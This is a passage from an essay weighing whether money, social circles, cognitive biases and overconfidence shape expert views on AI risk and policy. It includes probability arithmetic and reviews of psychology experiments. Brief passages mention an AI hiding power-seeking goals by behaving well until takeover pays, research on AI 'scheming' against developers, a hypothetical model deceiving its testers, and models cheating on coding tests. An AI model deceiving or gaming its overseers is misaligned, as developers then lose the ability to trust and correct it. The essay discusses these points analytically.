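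Supporters of the book also answer that success with weak models is weak evidence about the first model strong enough to take over, because a failure at that point would be final. This is the main disagreement between the two sides, and it isn't a sign of bias in either. The criticism about testing applies mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei's warning, for example, rested partly on a break-in that had already happened.

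### Who pays for the warnings

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* does not discuss pay, but its readers soon did. One accused Mechanize's founders of motivated reasoning because they profit from faster AI. Another replied that MIRI depends on donors who fear AI, and that its leaders would lose their jobs if they announced the danger was small.

American charities have to publish what they pay their senior staff, but the strength of the incentive depends on the difference between what people earn while they hold a view and what they could earn after giving it up. Soares worked as a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and could probably return to a well-paid job in industry. MIRI has no shares that could make its staff rich, while Mechanize's founders could become extremely wealthy if the company succeeds. Barnett thought there was very little reason to believe that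 money had shaped Yudkowsky's views. He found the same suspicion about himself more plausible, though he said he had formed his views before he planned to start a company.

Yudkowsky said that a donor once gave him a large gift, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told his main financial supporter, who had backed a plan to build AI as fast as possible, that making AI safe might be a separate problem. His willingness to disappoint a donor is some evidence that his views do not depend on money, although both changes were towards greater alarm.

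Barnett thinks social circles influence people's views on AI more than money does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where the two can be hard to separate. Government agencies fund little alignment research, so safety groups rely on donors who already worry about AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Carlsmith left and that has since been renamed, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in the article.

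Funders and researchers often live, work and socialise together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has hired people from leading AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Many researchers publish on their own forums rather than in journals because they think peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere.

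A community formed in this way can lean towards alarm even if each member is honest. The applicants in the earlier hiring example put the risk at 10% on average. If a safety group attracts only those who put it above 13%, its staff's average will be about 16%. Newcomers can then mistake the group's views for the full range of opinion. In *Timelines to transformative AI*, someone new to AI safety collected forecasts and found that they leaned heavily towards near dates, probably because the most worried people were the easiest to find. The newcomer looked for sceptics to correct this.

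Insularity may also affect how researchers interpret experiments. Transformer quotes a group of scientists who compare research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers read too much into what their animals did, and the scientists fear that people who already worry about rogue AI will make the same mistake. The scientists take the risk seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

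None of this measures how much insularity has changed anyone's conclusions. Insularity can also distort research without making it more alarming. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks that too many people study the inner workings of models because Anthropic's leaders and associated funders favour that work. At OpenAI, the pressure seems to be against alarm. A former researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

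Worry is also common outside these circles. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, whether or not they belonged to the safety community. But only about 10% replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to do so.

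### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain how sincere campaigners can serve other people's interests. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported the laws because they made more money when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

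Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a small cartel of approved companies from start-ups and freely available models. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread fear of AI is probably a bootlegger too. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the large banks had after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms meant to restrain them left them bigger. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in start-ups.

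If he is right, large developers should support rules that small rivals would struggle to meet. The state laws don't fit this prediction well. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, so it puts little burden on small start-ups. Anthropic endorsed the law before it passed, but gave up little by doing so, because the law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic already published such plans.

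Large developers have not all lobbied for the same thing either. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws and promote a single national framework. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman's funding is evidence against the idea that state regulation mainly protects the leading companies. State regulation could still help Anthropic in particular if customers and legislators came to treat its existing practices as the standard.

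Amodei's proposal that leading companies agree to limit the speed of progress fits Andreessen's theory better. In other industries, competition authorities would treat an agreement among rivals to slow product development as a cartel. But people who sincerely feared a race would need such an agreement too. We could better judge its purpose from details such as whether new companies could join on equal terms and whether outsiders could enforce the limits against the founding companies.

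Even if someone calling for AI regulation clearly stood to profit from it, that would be little evidence about whether the warnings were right. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws whether or not Sunday drinking did any harm. Andreessen's argument is a good reason to read a proposed law carefully, but it is weak evidence that AI is safe.

### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Omission bias could also favour withholding, even if nobody gains money or status from it. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more severely than equal or greater harm caused by inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Vaccinating would reduce deaths as long as the vaccine killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many participants would accept it only if it killed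 far fewer. Connolly and Reb (2003) disputed this result and found little general preference for inaction in their own experiments.

Applied to AI, the argument is that a company will face outrage if it releases a model that kills a thousand people, but very little if it delays a model that would have cured a disease, even if a thousand people die in the meantime. For a legislator, however, passing a moratorium is the action and allowing development is the omission, because companies will keep building unless the legislator acts. The same bias could make companies too slow to release AI and governments too slow to regulate it.

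Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the current state of affairs because it is current. Knetsch (1989) gave one group of students a mug and another a chocolate bar, then offered both groups a swap. About 89% of those given a mug kept it, as did about 90% of those given chocolate. When a third group could choose either item, 56% took the mug, so most people's preference depended on what they already had.

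Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which they wrote about raising human intelligence. The test works as follows:

1. Choose something that can go up or down, and ask whether raising it would be bad overall.
2. If so, ask whether lowering it would also be bad.
3. If both changes would be bad, ask the person who thinks so to explain why the current level happens to be about the best one.
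4. If no good explanation is available, suspect status quo bias.

Someone who thinks that doubling the pace of AI progress would be bad and halving it would be good can easily pass the reversal test, so the test is no objection to supporters of withholding who want AI to progress much more slowly. The test is harder for people who oppose both a slowdown and a speed-up, because they have to explain why competition between a few companies has produced roughly the right pace.

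Someone who wants to halt AI at its present level can also be asked: if more powerful AI would be bad, would it be good to abolish the models we already have? If they say no, they have to explain why the best stopping point happens to be today. One reasonable explanation is that people have lived with today's models and know roughly what they do, whereas nobody knows what a much more powerful model would do.

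Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, imagines a shock and then its end. Suppose an earthquake destroyed chip factories and halved the pace of AI, and governments could restore the old pace with an emergency programme. Once the factories reopened, keeping the programme would make progress faster than before the earthquake. Someone who would start the programme and then cancel it has to explain why the old pace was worth restoring but not worth exceeding. A consistent supporter of withholding would not start the programme at all.

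### When a mistake cannot be undone

Supporters of withholding can reply that a test that treats "faster" and "slower" alike ignores the difference between their worst outcomes. People can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake, but nobody can correct a launch that kills everyone. Bostrom and Ord allowed for this kind of reply, since a special risk on one side can justify keeping things as they are.

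How much this matters depends on what people learn while they wait. In an invented example, a successful launch of superintelligence is worth 100 points, carrying on without it is worth 20, and extinction is worth 0. A launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so its average value is 90. A year's wait would reveal half of the fatal cases in time to cancel the launch, but would reduce the value of a successful launch by c points. The average value of waiting is

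0.9 × (100 − c) + 0.05 × 20 = 91 − 0.9c

Waiting is better only if c is below about 1.1. If extinction is scored as −100 because it also prevents all later generations, the limit rises to about 6.7. If the year would teach nothing, waiting brings a loss and no benefit, however bad extinction would be. So irreversibility is a good reason to wait only when waiting is likely to reveal or reduce a danger.

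Delay causes irreversible harm too, because people die during it. Barnett argued in 2025 that effective altruists who favour delay have underestimated this harm. In his account, they reason that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk outweighs years of delayed benefits. He accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but argues that an AI that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of its own. In that case, the main loss would be the lives of people alive now, and delaying AI's medical benefits would also shorten those people's lives. For their sake, he thinks acceleration makes sense if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and delay becomes reasonable above about 50%.

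Barnett suspects that support for delay often rests on an unstated preference for the human species. Critics replied that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would contain conscious beings, or anything else of value. Barnett answered that it could as easily be more valuable than ours as less, so this uncertainty favours neither side. One critic agreed that he had this preference, saying he would rather human civilisation continued than give way to AIs that had killed everyone. This preference is a value rather than a bias, and better evidence about AI would not change it. It would lead to error only if people who held it mistook it for an impartial calculation of what would be best for all minds.

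## The case that everyone is too confident

People who share values disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists what it calls experts' "guesstimates" of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, gives 0%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, give about 50%, while Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy give almost 100%.

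Whatever happens, some of these experts will have been almost certain of the wrong answer. Some observers go further and argue that nobody has the evidence to justify near certainty either way, so every camp should be less sure of itself. This charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It applies less to someone who says 50% than to someone who says 0% or 99%, because the first person claims to know much less.

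### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even though the training school's statistics showed his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, checked it in their heads and acted on it successfully.

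The two men expected to disagree, but they settled on the same conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can meet these conditions, and some of them could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers can't meet them, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help to predict it. Long-term political forecasters don't meet them either. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experienced experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

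AI strategy, the choice between accelerating, withholding and regulating, meets every condition poorly. Some parts of AI development are fairly regular. Larger training runs, for example, have tended to produce more capable models. But the effect of delaying a model or passing a law also depends on how rival companies and governments react, so estimating it partly requires long-term political forecasting. Superintelligence might also break patterns that held for weaker systems. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose years of ordinary fires had given them no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

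The opportunities for practice are even worse. Chess masters learn to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play. AI researchers get plenty of practice training and testing current models, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, and an official considering a moratorium has few comparable cases to learn from.

Feedback on AI strategy is slow or absent, and any that does arrive may be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true. Carlsmith (2021) pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that an AI with harmful long-term goals might behave well for years because seizing power was not yet worth the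 risk. If so, developers would learn from its good behaviour to trust it when they shouldn't. Barnett and colleagues would count the same years as evidence that training works, so the two sides disagree even about what counts as feedback.

Statistical formulas can sometimes replace unreliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with experts. The formulas clearly beat the experts in 63 studies, roughly matched them in 65 and did worse in 8. But building such a formula requires many similar past cases, and there are none for superintelligence.

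These conditions apply to intuition, but an explicit argument can be sound even about something that has never happened. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt because they could calculate from well-tested physics. There is no comparably well-tested theory of AI catastrophe, so people making arguments about it have to estimate most of the steps by intuition. How they arrange those steps can then greatly change the result.

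### How the form of an argument can fix its conclusion

Carlsmith estimated the risk by listing six things that would all have to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
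3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had come true. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable" and raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

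In a 2022 essay, Soares instead listed what humanity would need for AGI to go well. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AGI for good, researchers have to solve technical alignment, and the organisation that builds AGI has to function well enough to use it properly. He listed many narrower conditions under these headings. He put the risk of disaster above 90% because failing to meet any one of the main conditions would be enough to cause it.

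To see how much the form matters, take six conditions and give each an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If all six are needed for disaster, the risk is 26%. If all six are needed for success, the chance of success is 26% and the risk is 74%. In the second case the estimator was optimistic about every condition and still ended up with almost three times the risk of the first.

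The number of steps also affects the estimate. If a writer splits each of the six conditions into two and gives all twelve an 80% chance, the risk is 7% when disaster requires all twelve and 93% when success does. Even estimates as far apart as Carlsmith's and Soares's could come from similar judgements about each step. With six steps at 68% each, the risk is 10% if disaster requires all of them and 90% if success does.

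People can also multiply the wrong numbers. If six conditions each have an 80% chance and either all hold or all fail, the chance that all of them hold is 80%, not 26%. The risk is then 80% if disaster requires all six and 20% if safety does, which reverses which form of the argument gives the higher risk. Soares's conditions probably do tend to hold together, since a society competent enough to solve alignment may also be better at running its AI companies. Carlsmith warned that people may give the later steps on his own list probabilities that are too low, because it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true. Small biases in how people choose and weigh evidence could also build up over many judgements.

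The real lists differ in content as well as form. Carlsmith first estimates the chance that the dangerous kind of AI will exist by 2070, while Soares takes the arrival of AGI as given. Carlsmith also covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seize power, so other kinds, such as a war fought with AI weapons, would add to his figure. They also disagree about how hard alignment is, and rearranging the steps wouldn't resolve that. But anyone can write an argument in both forms and check whether the chances of disaster and success add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

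### What the experts disagree about

If experts disagreed mainly about checkable facts, some of them could justify their confidence by checking those facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, between 2018 and March 2026. They used AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then used the models to compare optimists' arguments with pessimists' and look for the premises at the root of each disagreement.

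Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises but 40% of these roots, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the roots. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots. Values made up 11% of the roots. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance.

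So the optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about things nobody can check yet, where intuition is least reliable. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project had opposing experts work together for months. It also traced their disagreement to causes and forecasts, and the experts still hardly converged.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and AI models did most of the classifying, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The study compared conclusions about risk rather than policy, so it could easily miss disputes about values, such as whether AI would be a worthy successor to humanity. The study also doesn't rule out bias, since a developer's wish to keep building could lead them to sincerely forecast that AI will improve gradually.

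Experts might also disagree because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that may develop its own drives and escape control.

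The first group tended to know less about research on AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

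His evidence for this is weak. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The most worried respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning. Each camp could therefore be overconfident because it knows too little about what the other camp studies.

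Field also asked people to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed people's views. He thinks people may be defensive and find it hard to revise their beliefs. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so he could have missed a modest effect. As in the AI Impacts survey, only about 10% of those invited replied, so people already interested in AI safety may be overrepresented.

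The camps may also be closer than their slogans suggest. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, because a risk can be overstated and still be large enough to worry about.

### Confidence on narrow questions

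A researcher who has trained hundreds of models may be right to feel confident that a certain method will make the next one cheat less on coding tasks, because she has had practice and gets an answer within days. The charge of overconfidence applies when she brings the same confidence to judging whether her company makes the world safer. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. Experts and the people watching them find it hard to see where the skill ends, because a mistaken intuition feels just like a sound one.

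People can be justifiably confident even when experts disagree, if they understand the opposing arguments well enough to find the mistake in them. But many people who believe they have done this are wrong. It is easier to show that one argument for disaster fails than to show that disaster is unlikely, because other arguments may still succeed.

Admitting uncertainty about AI risk doesn't settle which starting point to use for an estimate. Someone who starts from the fact that no technology has yet wiped out humanity will arrive at a lower risk than someone who starts from the power that greater intelligence gives humans over chimpanzees. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but far from airtight, partly because chimpanzees did nothing to design humans, while people can shape the AI they build.

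### From uncertainty to policy

Some people conclude from the range of expert estimates that the world should slow AI down, since nobody knows it is safe. Others conclude that governments shouldn't restrict it yet, since nobody knows it is dangerous. Both sides can call themselves cautious. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2001 about a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes only half the expected drivers will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many will cross. They are equally unsure about the traffic but are guarding against different mistakes.

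Suppose an official thinks the risk from AI could be anything from 1% to 50%, with every figure equally likely, so that her average is about 25%. She wants to minimise the total risk and is considering a delay that would add 0.5 percentage points of risk from other dangers. If the delay would cut the risk from AI by a tenth, it would remove about 2.5 points, and she should support it. If it would cut the risk from AI by only a hundredth, it would remove about 0.25 points, and she should oppose it. She is equally uncertain about the risk from AI in both cases, so the right choice depends on how much the delay would reduce that risk.

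People who argue that AI development should slow down because we don't know how dangerous it is must therefore also assume that a slowdown would reduce the danger by enough to outweigh its downsides. That could be false if, for example, only the careful companies slowed down. Some supporters of a slowdown rely instead on the moral principle that nobody may impose a risk of extinction on everyone else without first showing that the risk is very small. People can accept this principle however uncertain the risk is, but they still need a reason to think the proposed slowdown would prevent it.

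People who conclude that AI should not be restricted yet must assume that clear warnings will come in time to act on them. Carlsmith writes in his report that serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But he also writes that AI might improve too fast for governments to respond, or that dangerous systems might hide their intentions until it was too late. He adds that the retreat from nuclear power may have done more harm than good, so even a timely warning could lead to a bad law.

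Anyone who says AI is too unpredictable to forecast confidently should be just as unsure whether a slowdown would work or whether warnings would come in time.

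## Whether a motive can be shown to have moved a belief

Charges against AI developers and against people who warn about AI often rest on their motives. Some people think such charges settle nothing, because a critic can find a motive for any opponent and the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

This view came up in an online discussion of a survey in which experts on AI risk saw more danger than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. One participant suggested that the experts' jobs and status depended on the danger being high. Another replied that this explanation was too easy to vary, because someone could just as easily say that AI developers play down the risk to protect their own profits and status, or make the same claim about experts on nuclear war or climate change. The person who replied accepted that motivated reasoning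 might explain some of the gap, but asked for further evidence. Someone also said that status might matter, but doubted that job security mattered much, because people who work on AI risk have skills that many employers want.

The reply resembles Alexander's answer to Taylor, and it is right that an explanation that fits everyone can't show who is biased. But motives could still be distorting beliefs on one side or both. To find out, a researcher has to distinguish someone who believes a claim because she wants it to be true from someone who believes it because of what she already knew.

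### Two readers of one safety report

Suppose that Anna works for an AI company and Ben works for a safety charity. Both read a report saying that a new model deceived its testers. Before reading it, Anna thought there was a 10% chance that the model was deceptive, and Ben thought 90%. Both think there is a 70% chance that the testers did their job properly, in which case the report is right. Otherwise, the report was equally likely to say that the model was deceptive or that it wasn't.

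On these assumptions, a deceptive model would get such a report 85% of the time and an honest model 15% of the time. Anna's new estimate should therefore be

(0.1 × 0.85) ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 39%

and Ben's should be 98%. They should also disagree about the report itself. Anna should now think it 68% likely that the testers botched the job, and Ben only 19%. Ben may well accuse Anna of dismissing the report to protect her shares, but so far neither of them has a motive. They started from different prior beliefs, meaning what they thought before they saw the new evidence, and a report that surprises someone is more likely, from where she stands, to be wrong. As Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out, people may be perfectly rational when they discard information that is far from what they already believed.

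Suppose now that Anna has a motive. Everything she knew before the report would justify a 50% chance that the model was deceptive, but her wish for a successful launch divides the odds by nine, which brings her down to 10%. When she reads the report, she gives the same answers as the unmotivated Anna, 39% and 68%. Their answers would also have matched if the report had cleared the model, so nobody could tell the two Annas apart by watching how they react to evidence.

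The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021; journal version 2025). He modelled people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. Each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person with different prior beliefs who would end up believing the same things after any evidence. Researchers usually observe only a proxy for a motive, such as a person's party or employer, and people with different employers tend to have different prior beliefs too. So comparing how company staff and campaigners respond to a report can't show which of them is motivated. It can't show that anyone is unmotivated either, because Anna's reaction may have been motivated even if a rational person could have reacted the same way.

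The two Annas differ in how they reached their beliefs. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* distinguishes three kinds of reasoner by how they decide how much weight to give new evidence. An ideal reasoner uses standards that lead towards the truth, a person with confirmation bias uses her existing beliefs, and a politically motivated reasoner uses her loyalties. If her loyalties also shaped her existing beliefs, her motivated reasoning will look like confirmation bias.

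Asking people about their motives can be informative. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people notice themselves favouring a belief on moral grounds and approve of it, although psychologists have long assumed that people can't see their own biases. Someone who thinks it would be wrong to slow down a cure, or to gamble with other people's lives, might admit that this influences what they believe. Self-reports will still miss any motive that people don't notice or would be ashamed of.

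A better method is to create the motive in an experiment. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars of political beliefs now agree that a test has to do this, though he argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly.

### Giving people a side at random

Assigning a motive at random avoids Little's problem, because the people in each group should start with the same beliefs on average. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) began a series of experiments that used this method with a mock lawsuit. In one of them, 160 students read identical facts about an injured motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each student to negotiate for one side and asked what a judge would award. Students on the motorcyclist's side predicted $38,953 on average,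 while those on the driver's side predicted $24,426.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people evaluated the information selectively, and that this bias caused negotiations to break down. The effect of timing supports this conclusion, because the gap was larger when people learned which side they were on before reading the facts than when they learned it afterwards, even though both groups read the same facts.

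Being assigned to a side can quickly bias people's predictions, even without years of loyalty or a large salary. Spamann (2024) assigned law students to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case, or to sit as judges. After 40 minutes or less with the case, more than half of those representing the petitioner, the party that had brought the appeal, predicted that the petitioner would win. Fewer than a fifth of those on the other side did, and the share among judges was in between. Real lawyers' predictions also lean towards their own clients, but Spamann notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so their predictions may have influenced their choice. The same problem affects any comparison of outsiders with staff at AI companies such as Anthropic, because people aren't randomly assigned to work there.

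Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order in which people receive information to find out which motives matter. A rational person who receives two pieces of information should reach the same belief whichever comes first. If the order affects her belief, the first piece has probably changed how she handled the second.

In their first experiment, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans judged six real ballot proposals. Each participant learned which party's politicians supported a proposal and read a reason for or against it. Party endorsements had no more influence on people who saw them before the reasons than on people who saw them afterwards, so the experiment found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how they read the reasons. People did give ratings about 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, to reasons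 that fitted their existing opinion, but that difference alone does not prove motivated reasoning.

In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that having to argue matters more than party loyalty alone. They suggest, more speculatively, that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

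If this carries over to AI, the people who argue about it for a living, such as chief executives, lobbyists and campaigners, are probably the most likely to be biased. A company researcher who only tests models might be less biased than a colleague who defends the company in public, even if they own the same number of shares. But the participants had nothing to lose when they voted on a ballot proposal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to someone who would lose millions of dollars by changing her mind.

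### What people do with unwelcome evidence

Motives can also make people reason better. Dawson and colleagues (2002) showed this with a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. The solver sees four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back", and has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Most people turn over the vowel, but they also need to turn over the even number, because a vowel on its other side would break the rule. In a 2017 review of 228 experiments, about a quarter of people chose the even number.

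Dawson and colleagues gave some participants a rule that they badly wanted to be false, because it implied they might die early or expressed a negative stereotype about them. About 50% of them looked properly for evidence against the rule, compared with about 15% of people who had no such reason to dislike it.

This suggests that an AI company's engineers will be good at finding flaws in a report that threatens a launch, and that campaigners will be good at finding flaws in a report that clears the model. The flaws they find may well be real, but each group will tend to accept the reports it likes without much scrutiny, even though flaws are just as common in those.

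Taber and Lodge (2006) found the same lopsided scrutiny in politics. They asked people to judge the strength of political arguments and told them to set their feelings aside. Those with the strongest opinions and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to attack them. The bias in this group's ratings reached 30–40%, compared with the 8–16% typical of such experiments. But the study doesn't show that a wish caused the extra scrutiny, because participants already held their opinions, and an unmotivated person may also want to look twice at an argument that contradicts what she knows.

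People also tend to choose reading that agrees with them. Hart and colleagues (2009) combined many experiments in which people picked articles or arguments from a list, and found that the odds of choosing something that agreed with them were 1.92 times the odds of choosing something that didn't. If the choice would otherwise be even, people would pick the item they agree with about 66% of the time. Here too, the cause may not be a wish, since people tend to think that sources they agree with are more reliable.

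Celniker and Ditto (2024) came closer to separating wishes from prior beliefs. They asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies. Participants gave much lower ratings when the results clashed with their politics than people who didn't know the results did. The researchers also measured what participants expected to be true, and found that preferences affected the ratings separately from those expectations. But they did not assign the preferences, so some of that effect might come from prior beliefs that their questions failed to capture.

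Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, tested for the influence of motives in a way that kept prior beliefs from affecting the result. He asked people for a median guess about some fact, such as a crime figure, so that each person thought the true answer was equally likely to be higher or lower. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. A person with no motive would find both messages equally believable, but people put more trust in messages that pushed them towards what they would like to believe. Thaler found this for immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws.

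None of these experiments tested people who set AI strategy. Their participants were mostly students or people paid to answer online surveys, and many of the questions were about American politics. But Thaler's design would suit AI well. A researcher could ask company staff and campaigners to guess how often a particular model cheated in a published test, tell each person that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess, and see which messages each group trusts.

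### Findings that did not hold up

Some of the most alarming claims about motivated reasoning have failed to replicate, including the backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more strongly. Researchers originally found it when correcting claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but Wood and Porter (2019) could not reproduce it even in fairly similar cases. People may resist unwelcome evidence, but it usually moves them at least a little in the right direction.

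Another claim was that intelligent people are more biased because they are better at defending what they want to believe. Experiments on "motivated numeracy" seemed to show that people who were good with numbers were more likely to misread data that clashed with their politics, but later studies have not confirmed this. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with what an unbiased reasoner would have concluded from the same evidence, and found that people who thought more analytically came closer to that benchmark.

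An author's intelligence is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a sophisticated argument about AI as rationalisation. But intelligence and knowledge of a subject don't usually remove bias either, so experts can't claim to be exempt.

### How small biases might add up

Most of the measured effects are modest. Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before moving into AI alignment, argued in 2026 that they could still produce large errors, because people form complicated beliefs in several stages and a bias can enter at each one. A person frames a question, selects evidence, judges it and later remembers some of it. At each stage she may also pick up the biases of people she trusts, so there are eight ways for bias to enter.

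Herd expressed each bias as a Bayes factor, as if it were a piece of evidence for the conclusion that the person favours. These are his figures for a typical thinker:

| Stage | Own bias | Bias from trusted people | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | Both are guesses |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Hart and colleagues for the first; a guess for the second |
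| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Experiments on rating arguments for the first; a guess after reading a few studies for the second |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Experiments with mixed results for the first; a guess for the second |

The person's own biases multiply to

1.25 × 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 2.926

and those from other people to

1.25 × 2 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 3.08

Together they give a factor of 2.926 × 3.08 ≈ 9.01. Herd then makes an adjustment because the biases will not all push in the same direction. He guesses a correlation of 0.7 and in effect keeps 70% of the excess over 1:

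1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) ≈ 6.6

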